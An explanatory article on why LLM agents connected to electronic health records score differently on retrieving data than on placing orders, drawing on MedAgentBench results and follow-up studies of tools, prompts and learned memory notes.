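# Query and action success in LLM agents: why models that retrieve medical records well can still fail at modifying them

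## What is the difference between querying a medical record and acting on it?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or clinic uses to keep medical records and place orders. Doctors and nurses read it to find a patient's diagnoses, test results and current drugs. They also write in it to record a blood pressure, prescribe a medicine or request a scan, and other people act on what they write. Researchers have begun to connect large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, to EHRs as agents. The model gets an instruction in ordinary English and can then look things up in the record (a query) or change it (an action). Queries and actions differ in how many things the agent has to get right and in what happens when it gets one wrong, although both are short structured messages to the same server.

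### How an agent reaches the record

An agent usually accesses the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for structuring and exchanging EHR data. Each item in the record is a typed "resource". A Patient resource holds someone's name and date of birth, an Observation holds a lab result or a vital sign, a MedicationRequest holds a drug order, and a ServiceRequest holds an order for a lab test, a scan or a referral.

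Programs read and create resources with the same kinds of web request that a browser uses. A GET request fetches data, and a POST request sends the server a new resource to store. HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, specifies that the server should then give the new resource an identifier and reply "201 Created". The server should reply with code 400 if the data are invalid, and with 422 if the content breaks its own business rules. PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests replace, amend and remove existing resources.

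GET usually means reading and POST usually means writing, but FHIR also lets a program send a search by POST. Some hospitals prefer this because it keeps patient details out of the web address. So a hospital that wants a read-only agent can't rely on the request type alone and has to check whether the request changes the record.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors, uses a minimal version of the agent loop. At each turn, the model receives the instruction and everything that has happened so far, then makes one or more tool calls, such as a search for the patient's lab results. The agent scaffold, meaning the prompt, tools, memory and control loop around the model, sends each call to the server and adds the reply to the history. The loop stops when the model gives a final response or after 100 turns.

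The agent sees only the parts of the record it asks for, so it decides without the rest. Unlike a read, a write changes the record, so a later search can return the agent's own entry alongside everyone else's.

### Tasks and scores

A query task only requires the agent to read the medical record, while an action task may require the agent to change it, usually after some reading. Sometimes the right action is to change nothing. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the agent did each task correctly. The query success rate is the share of query tasks marked correct, and the action success rate is the same share for action tasks.

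These rates normally describe single attempts. The chance that one attempt succeeds is called pass@1. The chance that all of k attempts succeed is called pass^k, and it is closer to what a ward needs from a tool it uses every day. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026 and the best of the twelve that Liu and colleagues tested, had a pass@1 of 46.3% and a pass^3 of 28.0%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 46.3% chance of success, all three attempts would succeed only about 10% of the time. The actual rate is higher because the model gets some tasks right nearly every time and others hardly ever.

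### One potassium order, step by step

Low blood potassium is a common disorder. Its milder symptoms include weakness and fatigue, and severe deficiency can cause cardiac arrhythmia and death, according to AMBOSS, a medical reference work. Even a small dosing error during treatment can stop the heart.

Take this instruction, adapted from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of LLM agents in a simulated EHR: check the patient's latest potassium and, if it is below 3.5, order replacement at 10 mEq per 0.1 below, with a repeat test the next morning. (A milliequivalent, or mEq, is a unit of amount for charged particles. For potassium, 1 mEq/L is the same as 1 mmol/L.)

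The agent sends a GET request for this patient's potassium results and finds that the latest is 3.2 mEq/L. If the task were only to report the value, it could answer and stop there. To carry out the instruction, it also has to work out the dose. The value is 0.3 below 3.5, or three steps of 0.1, so the dose is 3 × 10 = 30 mEq. The agent then needs two POST requests, because the drug and the blood test are different types of resource. One creates a MedicationRequest for 30 mEq of potassium, and the other creates a ServiceRequest for a potassium test at 8 am the next day.

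| What the agent must get right | In the example | One way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **To report the value** | | |
| Patient | The person in the instruction | Someone with a similar record number |
| Test code | Potassium in blood serum | Potassium in urine |
| Latest result | 3.2, by date and time | An older result higher up the list |
| Unit | mEq/L | A value on another scale |
| **To place the order as well** | | |
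| Comparison | 3.2 is below 3.5 | Ordering for a normal value |
| Dose | 30 mEq | 3 mEq, or 300 |
| Drug code | Potassium to take by mouth | A different product |
| Route | Oral | Into a vein |
| Status | Active | Draft, when the task calls for a live order |
| Destination | The pharmacy and laboratory that serve this patient | A location that cannot fill the order |
| Follow-up time | 8 am tomorrow | 8 am today |

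Houston Methodist's *Acute Care Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), a hospital order form, gives the same potassium range in mEq/L and, one line down, in mEq/dL, which read literally is ten times as much. A nurse will probably correct the error without noticing it, but a program that converts units might take the second range literally.

Some rows require further decisions. The review *Potassium Homeostasis and the Systemic Consequences of Intracellular Potassium Deficiency* recommends oral potassium for stable patients with a mild or moderate deficiency. It reserves intravenous potassium, with continuous heart monitoring, for severe cases and for patients who cannot take or absorb an oral dose. AMBOSS gives a maximum rate of 10–20 mEq an hour through a peripheral vein, so 30 mEq would take at least an hour and a half. For its lowest-dose case, the Houston Methodist form already specifies the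 dose (20 mEq in 100 mL), the frequency (once), the shortest infusion time (60 minutes), the type of line (central only) and a repeat potassium test eight hours after the dose. An agent that writes an order from scratch has to supply such details itself.

The server may accept an order even if some details are missing. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* requires the status, the intent, the medication and the patient (or group of patients), but dosage instructions are optional. An order for potassium with no dose is therefore valid FHIR, and the server can accept it unless the hospital has added rules of its own. A "201 Created" response means that the server stored the order, not that the order makes medical sense.

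If the latest value is 4.1, the right action is to order neither the drug nor the repeat test. The task is then shorter, but success depends entirely on getting the comparison right.

The rule of 10 mEq per 0.1 mEq/L implies a linear response, but in critically ill patients the response isn't linear. *Estimation of Potassium Changes Following Potassium Supplements* reports that in patients with a mild deficiency, intravenous treatment raised potassium by an average of 0.2 mEq/L after 20 mEq, as the rule predicts, but by only 0.3 after 40, 0.4 after 60 and 0.3 after 80. *Don’t stop the heart*, a test of LLMs on potassium dosing, argues that a single rule leaves out most of the clinical difficulty. On 20 more realistic cases, GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, averaged 45% accuracy, and 65% when given written dosing principles. The answer key may explain part of that shortfall, since clinicians in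 an accompanying survey agreed with the recommended management only about two-thirds of the time. The potassium task is best read as a test of whether an agent can carry out a rule that someone else has chosen.

### Why the longer task fails more often

The first four rows of the table make up the whole query task and the start of the action task. An action usually contains a query in this way, but if the instruction supplies a blood pressure and asks the agent to record it, the agent has little to look up beyond the right patient. An agent can also retrieve the wrong value and still act correctly if both values fall on the same side of a threshold. For example, an agent that retrieves yesterday's 4.0 instead of today's 4.1 will still correctly order nothing. But when the dose depends on the value, a wrong value almost always leads to a wrong order.

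Some arithmetic shows how much the extra length could matter. Suppose that each row is one step and that each step succeeds independently with probability 0.97. Then:

- four steps all succeed with probability 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89
- eleven steps all succeed with probability 0.97¹¹ ≈ 0.72

An agent that is equally accurate at reading and writing would thus score 89% on the four-step query and 72% on the eleven-step order. This 17-point gap can arise without any special weakness at writing. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues redesigned the agent for that benchmark in *MedAgentBench v2*, and they put the bar for clinical use above 95% accuracy. To reach 95%, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time on the order and 98.7% of the time on the query.

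This is an illustration, and real errors are not independent. Chen and colleagues print a plan that their agent wrote for the potassium task. The original wording asks the agent to order replacement if the level is low and to "pair this order" with a morning potassium test. The agent took the test to be required whether or not the potassium was low. An agent that reads the instruction this way will order an unnecessary test for every patient with a normal value, while patients with low potassium get exactly the right orders. That is a single error repeated down the patient list, and the 0.97 model has no place for it. (The researchers concede that a person could misread the phrase too.)

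Errors within one task are also correlated. If the agent fetches the wrong result, the comparison and the dose may both be wrong too, so it makes little sense to count three independent errors. A rejection from the server can also give the agent a chance to fix a malformed order, so an early failure need not be final. The true figure for eleven steps could therefore be above or below 72%.

### Who has to live with the mistake

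A wrong answer to a query goes to the person who asked, who may find it odd, check the chart or ignore the answer. It can affect the patient only if someone acts on it. People do act on wrong answers, so querying has risks too.

A wrong entry reaches people who never asked the agent anything. The pharmacist and the nurse see a potassium order, and the EHR's own software may take it into account when it checks the next prescription. HL7's *Medicationrequest status* distinguishes "active" orders, which staff can act on, from "draft" orders, which are not actionable yet, for instance because someone still needs to sign them off. Draft orders and limits on an agent's permissions are the obvious ways to contain a bad write. There is also a status for mistakes, "entered in error", and its definition includes a warning that the pharmacy may already have dispensed the drug and the patient may have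 taken some of it. Deleting the order doesn't help with that, because a deletion in FHIR removes the record without implying any change to what the record describes.

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has documented the effects of bad entries in two cases, both involving ordinary software rather than AI agents. The first concerns the destination row of the table. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes a new EHR that let clinicians pick locations that did not always match the order. The system sent mismatched orders to a queue that nobody knew to check, while clinicians saw them as having gone through. It failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders between October 2020 and June 2021, and reviewers later identified 149 adverse events, two of them major. One of the major events involved a lost order for follow-up psychiatric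 care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled the appointment, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand.

In the second case, errors in drug codes spread to hospitals that had not installed the new system. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) reports that a coding error attached wrong medication identifiers to mail-order prescriptions on their way to a shared repository. Hospitals on the old system used that repository to check new prescriptions against a patient's existing drugs and allergies, and those checks no longer worked properly. Together with related transmission errors, the fault left about 250,000 patients potentially at risk, and the VA could not determine which of them had been harmed. The supplier patched the software in April 2023, a week after staff found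 the fault, but the patch corrected only new prescriptions. Wrong identifiers from as far back as October 2020 stayed in the repository. The VA's pharmacy council eventually withdrew its request for corrected data and accepted that the bad entries would remain until the prescriptions expired.

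## How large was the gap when it was first measured, and what produced it?

MedAgentBench, the benchmark behind the potassium task, was the first to give LLM agents separate scores for reading a medical record and for changing one. Yixing Jiang, Kameron Black and five colleagues at Stanford released it as a preprint in January 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it later that year. On average, the twelve models they tested passed 49% of query tasks and 42% of action tasks. That average gap is modest, but the gap varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best model overall, scored 31 points higher on queries than on actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest action score, scored 19 points lower on queries than on actions.

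All twelve models are now out of date, so their scores don't describe current models. The reasons for the gap still matter because the advice to start with retrieval came from these scores. Writing to the record also seems to have been a smaller part of the problem than the two averages suggest.

### A hundred patients and ten kinds of task

Physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which come in ten families of 30. Tasks in the same family give much the same instruction for different patients. The patients are real people from Stanford's clinical data warehouse, with identifying details removed and dates shifted. Stanford ML Group, the lab that hosts the benchmark's website, gives their average age as 58 and counts 785,207 records for 100 people. About 72% of the records are observations, such as lab results and vital signs, and fewer than 3% are drug orders. But when Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues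 (2026) unpacked the server for *Same Patient, Different Order*, they found 695 patients. The tasks name only 98 of them, and the rest are background that the agent has to search through.

The agent receives the instruction, the codes it will need, the dosing rule if there is one, and a fixed date and time to treat as the present. It has nine FHIR functions, such as searching lab results or creating a drug order, and up to eight rounds. In each round it sends a GET request, sends a POST request, or finishes with an answer. In the original scaffold, the agent writes these requests as plain text, including the web address.

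Each model gets one attempt at each task, at temperature 0, where it always picks its most likely next word. The designers allowed only one attempt because a single incorrect action can have serious consequences for a patient.

A program then grades the transcript. For a query, it compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. For an action, it uses rules to check whether the agent should have sent a POST request and, if so, whether the request has the right patient, code, dose and unit. The requests never reach the record server, so the program grades the order as the agent wrote it.

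Half of the families are queries, which ask for things like a patient's age, a recent lab result or the average glucose over the past 24 hours. The other half are these five:

| Instruction | When the agent should write something |
|---|---|
| Record a blood pressure | Always |
| Order a referral to orthopedic surgery | Always |
| Check magnesium and order replacement if it is low | Only if the last level is recent and low |
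| Check potassium and, if it is low, order replacement and a morning test | Only if the last level is low |
| Report the last HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and order a new test if it is over a year old | Only if the last result is over a year old or, according to the grader, missing |

Recording a blood pressure and ordering a referral are plain writes, because they always require the agent to add something to the record. The magnesium, potassium and HbA1c tasks are conditional orders, where the agent has to look something up and decide whether to write anything.

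### The scores

These are the original results, as Stanford ML Group lists them. The last column is the query score minus the action score, in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | Query | Action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Anthropic) | 69.67% | 85.33% | 54.00% | +31.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 64.00% | 72.00% | 56.00% | +16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 62.67% | 70.67% | 54.67% | +16.0 |
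| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 62.00% | 52.67% | 71.33% | −18.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 56.33% | 59.33% | 53.33% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 51.67% | 54.67% | 48.67% | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 51.33% | 38.67% | 64.00% | −25.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 46.33% | 50.00% | 42.67% | +7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 38.33% | 34.00% | 42.67% | −8.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 19.33% | 38.67% | 0.00% | +38.7 |
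| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | 18.00% | 25.33% | 10.67% | +14.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B (Mistral AI) | 4.00% | 8.00% | 0.00% | +8.0 |
| Unweighted mean | 45.3% | 49.1% | 41.5% | +7.6 |

Nine of the twelve models did better on queries than on actions. MedAgentBench names two exceptions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5, but its table shows a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The nine-to-three split is weak evidence, because if each model were equally likely to do better on either type of task, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time.

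Gemma 2 and Mistral failed every action task and account for half of the average gap. The other ten models average 54% on queries and 50% on actions, a gap of 4.5 points. However, a hospital choosing a model in early 2025 would have picked one from the top of the table, and the top three all did much better on queries, by 31, 16 and 16 points. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was two points behind GPT-4o overall but did better on actions than on queries.

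*Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found similar results on the same 300 tasks, using three newer open models that a hospital could run on its own hardware. Without any added help, the models averaged 45% on queries and 38% on actions. The gap again varied by model. GLM4-32B did 14 points better on queries and Qwen3-30B-A3B 8 points better, while Qwen3-32B did slightly better on actions.

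### Five families against five

Each half of the benchmark has 150 tasks, grouped into families of 30. The tasks in a family differ mainly in the patient, so a model that misunderstands the instruction can fail nearly all of them. Each family accounts for 20 points of the query or action success rate, which is more than GPT-4o's entire gap of 16 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the first ten tasks of each action family, five times at each of two temperatures. It passed all 100 runs that required recording a blood pressure and none of the 100 that required ordering a referral, though both are plain writes. Someone who tested only one of these families would have concluded that the model either writes perfectly or can't write at all.

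The sample size for judging whether agents are worse at acting than at looking things up is therefore closer to ten than to 300. The tasks measure quite precisely how Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did on these five kinds of lookup and five kinds of action, but they are much weaker evidence about other kinds.

### Plain writes and conditional orders

MedAgentBench also sorts the tasks by number of steps. It classes the 90 tasks with three or more steps as hard, and the three conditional families together also contain 90 tasks. If these are the same tasks, the scores by difficulty and by task type imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 passed all 60 plain writes but only 21 of the 90 conditional orders, or 23%.

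This is an inference from totals, and a count by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on it. They list four families as needing three or more tool calls: the three conditional ones and a query family that involves averaging. Four families would make 120 hard tasks, not 90. They may be counting differently, since tool calls in their redesigned agent are not the same as steps in the original, but the match at 90 could also be a coincidence.

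Part of the inference follows from the totals alone. Claude passed 81 action tasks, and only 60 tasks are plain writes, so at least 21 of its passes came from conditional orders, and 60 and 21 is the most lopsided split possible. By the same subtraction, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 107 passes, got at least 47 conditional orders right, and Qwen2.5 at least 36. If the inference is correct, both models did much better than Claude on conditional orders, though far worse on lookups.

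If this is correct, Claude's action score depends mostly on how many families of each kind the designers included. The two plain and three conditional families they chose give 54%. Four plain families and one conditional one would have given 85%, the same as Claude's query score, so this model would have shown no gap. Five conditional families would have given 23%. It's hard to say which mix is right without knowing how often doctors give each kind of instruction.

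If the five families are a sample of everything a doctor might ask an agent to do, then scores of 100% on two of them and about 23% on the other three give the average a standard error of around 19 points, or more if scores differ among the three conditional families. An unlucky choice of families could therefore produce a gap of 31 points.

The inference also counts against the simplest explanation of the gap, that actions take more steps. If each step succeeds independently, passing 85% of four-step queries means getting each step right about 96% of the time, and eleven such steps would all succeed about 65% of the time. Claude's 23% on conditional orders would be far below that, and its 100% on plain writes would be above its own query score. That pattern would fit a few misunderstandings, each repeated across a family of tasks, rather than many small, unrelated slips.

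Some independent evidence suggests that conditions are the hard part. In *ART*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) built 600 new tasks in the MedAgentBench framework and ran two of the original models on them. The researchers, who work at the company Centific, aimed the tasks at known weaknesses, so low scores are partly by design.

| Type of new task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
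| Retrieve a lab value, original prompt | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| Retrieve a lab value, with an instruction to sort by date | 100% | 100% |
| Average values over 24 hours | 28% | 64% |
| Order something if a value is abnormal | 32% | 38% |

The conditional tasks here are harder than those in MedAgentBench in one respect. An instruction may ask for replacement if a value is "clinically low", so the agent has to know what counts as low for, say, an elderly man. The paper also describes its results as "projected" success rates, which leaves some doubt about whether the researchers ran every task. Averaging is a query, since the agent writes nothing, yet GPT-4o-mini did worse at it than at conditional orders. Plain retrieval went from about half right to entirely right with one extra instruction. These results still suggest that success depends on how much the agent has to work out between finding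 the data and finishing the task, which varies among both queries and actions.

### Most of the drug orders are ones the agent should not place

The magnesium and potassium families mostly don't test prescribing, although they appear to. Only three of their 60 original tasks require a medication order, according to Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a study that plants errors in agents' transcripts. In the other 57, the right action is to order no drug.

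An agent that can read the record and report what it finds but can't write to it would fail both plain families and the three real drug orders. It could still pass the other 57 medication tasks, which make up 38% of the action half, as well as any HbA1c tasks where the last result is recent. So an action score of 40% could come from an agent that writes competently but handles conditions badly, or from one that never writes anything. Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemma 2 and Mistral all scored below 38% on actions.

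By this count, if Claude passed only 21 conditional orders, it must have failed at least 36 medication tasks in which the right action was to leave the patient's drugs alone. An inability to write a valid prescription can't explain those failures.

An agent can fail such a task by ordering something anyway, like the agent that misread "pair this order" to mean that every patient needed a morning test. At least 27 of the 30 potassium tasks involve a patient who needs no potassium, so that misreading alone can make an agent fail 27 tasks and lower its action success rate by 18 points. That agent ran on GPT-4.1, which wasn't among the original twelve models, and it's unclear how many of the twelve misread the phrase the same way.

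Chen and colleagues, who built that agent, also describe a worse version of the mistake, in which it ordered the potassium itself regardless of the patient's level. The grader counts either mistake as one failed task, even though unnecessary potassium can be dangerous and an unnecessary blood test is only a nuisance.

The instruction in the HbA1c family is to order a new test if the last result is more than a year old, but it doesn't say what to do for patients who have no result at all. One could reasonably treat a missing result like an old one and order the test, or decide that the condition isn't met and do nothing. The agent that Chen and colleagues built sometimes placed the order and sometimes didn't. The correction they gave it shows that the grader requires both an answer of −1 for the missing value and a new order. An agent that read the instruction literally and ordered nothing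 would lose the point for every such patient.

Mantravadi and colleagues report the opposite mistake, in which agents wrongly withheld treatment. In their analysis of MedAgentBench's potassium tasks, agents classified nine borderline values of 2.0–2.2 mg/dL as "not low" although the reference answer called for replacement. Nine such cases are hard to reconcile with Ghafouri's count of three. Several runs of the same task might explain the difference, but the unit suggests that these were magnesium results, which American laboratories report in mg/dL. If so, the agents were right, because 2.0–2.2 mg/dL is a normal magnesium level.

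A decision not to act is also harder to grade than an action. Among 587 runs that MedAgentBench's grader accepted, Ghafouri found nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the lab result that would justify that decision. The grader gives these agents the same credit as an agent that checked. These runs are only 1.5% of those accepted, so they hardly change the scores, but on a ward it would matter a good deal whether the agent had checked.

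An agent can correctly place no order and still fail the task. In the runs by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B never placed an order on a magnesium task. At least seven of the ten magnesium tasks they used required no order, because only three in the whole benchmark require one. Yet the model passed only 4 of its 50 runs at the lower temperature, so at least 31 runs failed even though no order was needed and none was placed. Some may have broken down before the end. Others probably failed because of the agent's final answer.

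### A sentence where a number should be

An agent can find the right value and still fail because it writes the value in the wrong format. MedAgentBench reports that models often answered in a full sentence where the task called for a number. If the reference answer is 1.8, the grader marks "The latest magnesium level is 1.8 mg/dL" wrong. Chen and colleagues encountered the same strict matching, and one of the mistakes they had to correct was a number in quotation marks, which a program reads as text. Mantravadi and colleagues also report full timestamps in place of dates. A doctor would accept any of these answers, but the strictness isn't completely arbitrary, because a program that passes the value on to other software might not.

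Other format failures come earlier in the run. The original agent writes its own web requests, and Chen and colleagues found that it often got the address or parameters wrong. For newer models, Yang and colleagues report that 14.7% of tasks with Qwen3-30B-A3B ended in an invalid request. GLM4-32B left 35% of tasks unfinished, about half of them because it ran out of rounds.

Format failures lower both success rates, and their effect on the gap depends on which tasks they affect. If they are equally common in queries and actions, the gap shrinks. For example, a model might get 90% of queries and 60% of actions right when its output is correctly formatted. If format failures spoil 30% of each, its success rates fall to 63% and 42%, and the gap narrows from 30 points to 21.

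In a query task, the grader checks only the final answer, so an agent that replies with a sentence instead of a number fails. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the grader checks only the agent's request in three of the five action families, so the wording of the final answer doesn't affect the result. A model that makes sound decisions but tends to reply in sentences could therefore do better on actions than on queries. This may have happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5, but confirming it would require their transcripts.

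Malformed POST requests lower success on action tasks but not on query tasks, which don't need them. An order also has many more fields than a search, so there are more places to make an error. This could explain why a weak model fails every plain write. It doesn't fully explain Gemma 2, which passed 58 queries but failed all 150 action tasks, including the 57 medication tasks that required no drug order. A model that never attempted a write should have passed some of those. Gemma 2 may have tried to place an order every time, but the totals don't show whether it did.

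Stanford HAI's article *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) gives a more clinical account of the failures. It reports that many models struggled with nuanced reasoning, complex workflows and interoperability between healthcare systems. The conditional families do require some reasoning, but interoperability can't explain these scores because the benchmark runs on a single server with one set of codes. Misreading "pair this order" or putting a number in quotation marks is also a more ordinary error than any of the three problems the article lists.

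### The case for starting with retrieval

MedAgentBench concludes that hospitals could begin by using agents for retrieval and leave actions until later, since most models had a higher success rate on queries. The advice is sensible, but the paper's data support only part of it.

The scores do support it for certain models. A hospital that had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 for either these lookups or this mix of actions should have chosen the lookups. By the same reasoning, it should have chosen the actions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but few people would have followed that advice. That suggests the real argument for starting with retrieval is that an incorrect medical order is harder to contain than an incorrect answer. This is a good argument, and it would be just as strong if the two success rates were equal.

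The scores also don't show that retrieval was ready. Claude's 85% means it failed 22 of 150 lookups, or about one in seven. Some of those 22 answers may have been correct values in the wrong format. Others may have been results from the wrong day, which a doctor is much less likely to notice. The success rate counts both errors equally, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect from the kinds of failures in either half of the benchmark.

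If Claude did pass all 60 plain writes, accuracy alone would suggest a different order of deployment. Recording a dictated blood pressure would come first, at 100%, then looking things up, and deciding whether a patient needs a drug would come last by a wide margin. That ranking doesn't account for the consequences of errors, but it does suggest that "actions" was too broad a category to postpone as a whole.

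Black, a physician and co-author of MedAgentBench, told Stanford HAI in September 2025 that before anyone uses these agents, "we need to know how often and what type of errors are made". MedAgentBench provided a first estimate of how often they occur. In follow-up studies, the team had already seen surprising improvement from newer models, especially after accounting for the error patterns in the original results, and Black thought agents might be ready for basic clinical "housekeeping" sooner than people had expected.

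## How much of the gap do better tools, prompts and training remove?

The gap in the first MedAgentBench scores had several possible causes: garbled web requests, misread conditions and answers in the wrong format. Each has an obvious fix, which also tests whether it contributes to the gap. If agents fail at actions because they garble requests, a tool that builds the requests for them should raise the action success rate. Researchers have since tried better tools, prompts, memories and training, and the best overall scores on the benchmark have risen from 70% to between 94% and 98%, which leaves little room for a gap. But most of these studies changed several things at once and published only an overall score, and a good part of the improvement seems to come from learning the conventions of this particular benchmark.

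### New tools for the same tasks

Chen and colleagues kept the benchmark's tasks and its simulated record but rebuilt the agent scaffold. They made four main changes:

- Named tools, such as one that searches lab results and one that creates a drug order, replaced the web requests that the agent used to write by hand.
- A calculator took over the arithmetic.
- A "finish" tool made the agent give its final answer in the right data type.
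- A new prompt told the agent to restate the instruction, pick out any conditions and write a plan before acting. It also showed examples of well and badly formatted answers.

The new agent scored 91.0% with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best score in the original study was 69.67%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so the two results differ in both scaffold and model.

A fairer comparison holds the model fixed. *MedAgentGym* (2025), a training environment in which agents solve biomedical tasks by writing code, reports 57.63% for GPT-4.1 on MedAgentBench tasks. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.5% for the same model with no added guidance. Neither study used exactly the same 300 tasks (57.63% of 300 isn't a whole number), so the comparison is rough. Still, the new scaffold seems to have raised the unchanged model's score by 30 points or more.

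Chen and colleagues didn't test the four changes one at a time. They credit the calculator for the gain on averaging tasks, which are queries, and the new prompt for the gain on HbA1c tasks, which are actions. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating a cause by testing DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same tools in two arrangements. The model scored 69% when it planned its own steps and 87% when it followed a fixed sequence that the researchers had written in code, at almost exactly the same cost (about 65 cents per 100 tasks).

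The researchers had tuned that sequence on practice tasks, so they had done much of the interpreting in advance. A hospital could do the same for its ten most common orders, but not for every instruction a doctor might type.

Chen and colleagues also settled some questions of interpretation in their prompt. For instructions of the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z", one rule tells the agent to treat both Y and Z as conditional unless Z is clearly independent. The potassium instruction has this form. The prompt's examples of good answers also include −1, the benchmark's code for a missing value. These choices are legitimate because the aim was to fix known failures, but the 91.0% already reflects some study of the test.

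A fix can widen the gap without making the agent worse at anything. When Mantravadi and colleagues added an instruction to sort by date, plain retrieval became perfect, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap between retrieval and conditional orders grew from 16.5 points to 62.

### A memory written from the grader's verdicts

Chen and colleagues then gave their agent a memory of past failures, and its score rose from 91.0% (273 tasks) to 98.0% (294 tasks). After a failure, a model writes a short note on how to do that kind of task correctly, and the note goes into the agent's prompt for all later tasks.

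Much of the gain came from tasks with the two ambiguous instructions, one about the follow-up potassium test for patients with a normal level and the other about the HbA1c test for patients with no result on file. With the memory, the agent got every task of both kinds right. Without it, the agent must have misread the potassium instruction only some of the time. Misreading it every time would have caused at least 27 failures, but the agent failed only 27 tasks in total, and some of those were HbA1c tasks.

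The model that writes the notes is given the instruction, the agent's failed attempt and the grader's output, and is prompted to think about "what the evaluation function tests". The resulting HbA1c note mixes clinical judgement with benchmark conventions. Treating a missing result as an old one is clinically reasonable, but no doctor would ask for the value to be returned as −1. The lab code for the new order is somewhere in between, because an agent in a real hospital would also need the right code, but it might be a different one.

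The method can't distinguish between these lessons because it treats the grader's verdict as correct for all of them. If the grader had required agents to do nothing when the result was missing, the note would have stated that rule just as firmly. The same applies to thresholds. The sample note in the prompt defines "low" magnesium as below 1.5 mg/dL, and a hospital with a different cut-off would need a different note.

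Chen and colleagues' test of the memory makes it hard to tell how well the lessons generalize. They wrote notes from five failed tasks per family and held out the other tasks for testing. But a held-out potassium task repeats a question already covered by the note, with a different patient. The 98.0% may also include the tasks that the notes came from, because the agent's reported score on the four families with the most steps, 96.67%, matches 116 out of 120, and 120 is the total number of tasks in those families.

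Chen and colleagues report one sign of broader learning. After they added the HbA1c note, the agent also stopped misreading the potassium instruction, which the note doesn't mention. They think the agent had picked up how its users phrase things. But any extra note about conditions might make an agent more careful with them, which would be useful but less impressive.

Moll and colleagues tested this kind of memory again, in their own scaffold, and found no benefit for GPT-4.1. Its score went from 45.5% to 45.3% on held-out MedAgentBench tasks, and from 70.5% to 67.7% on the newer tasks that Chen and colleagues had written. One reason may be the amount of text in the memory, which grew to 332 notes in their runs with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. That is several times as many notes as Chen and colleagues can have used. The starting point also differed, and an agent that already scores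 91% and makes only two recurring errors may need only two good notes.

Their own method, GRASP, tests each note before keeping it. A model proposes a few changes to a small collection of notes, and the agent reruns 36 earlier tasks with each change, 18 it had failed and 18 it had passed. A change is kept only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and doesn't increase the number of failures among tasks the agent used to pass. With about five notes chosen this way, gpt-oss-120b rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. GPT-4.1 reached 84.9% with the same method. When the researchers switched off the check and accepted a single proposed change each time, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.1%, about the same as with no notes. It seems that a model can easily write plausible lessons from failures, but that these lessons help very little unless they are tested.

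On MedAgentBench task types that the agent had never practised on, GPT-5.4 (a newer OpenAI model, here set to low reasoning effort) passed 1.7% of tasks without notes and 80.6% with notes about other task types. Five notes are too few to teach a model medicine, so they must have supplied something that nearly all of these tasks required and that the model couldn't guess, most likely a rule about how to make requests or format answers. GPT-4.1 gained much less, rising from 0.3% to 27.2%.

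Moll and colleagues call what the agent learned "policies tuned to a benchmark rather than medical expertise". They also tested the MedAgentBench notes on FHIR-AgentBench, a set of questions about patient records with a different interface. The notes lowered gpt-oss-120b's score there from 51.5% to 47.2% because they led it to make malformed calls.

Conventions are still worth learning, since every hospital has its own codes, forms and cut-offs, which new doctors also have to learn. But a hospital has no grader with the right answer to every task, so a clinician would have to supply the corrections, and someone would have to recheck the notes whenever the software changed.

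### Three hundred new tasks

Chen and colleagues' new tasks are a better test of whether their agent had learned more than how to do the first benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's o3 drafted the new tasks, a physician selected the ten most clinically relevant types, and the researchers made 30 versions of each. The co-author who ran the agent hadn't seen the tasks and didn't adjust the agent for them. The agent passed 266 of the 300 (88.67%).

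That figure is close to an action success rate. Judging by the paper's descriptions, nine of the ten task families can require the agent to order or cancel something, such as a scan, a flu vaccine or a dose of naloxone for a patient on opioids. The tenth, which averages heart rates, is purely a query. Even if all 34 failures were in the other nine families, the agent would have passed 236 of their 270 tasks, or 87%.

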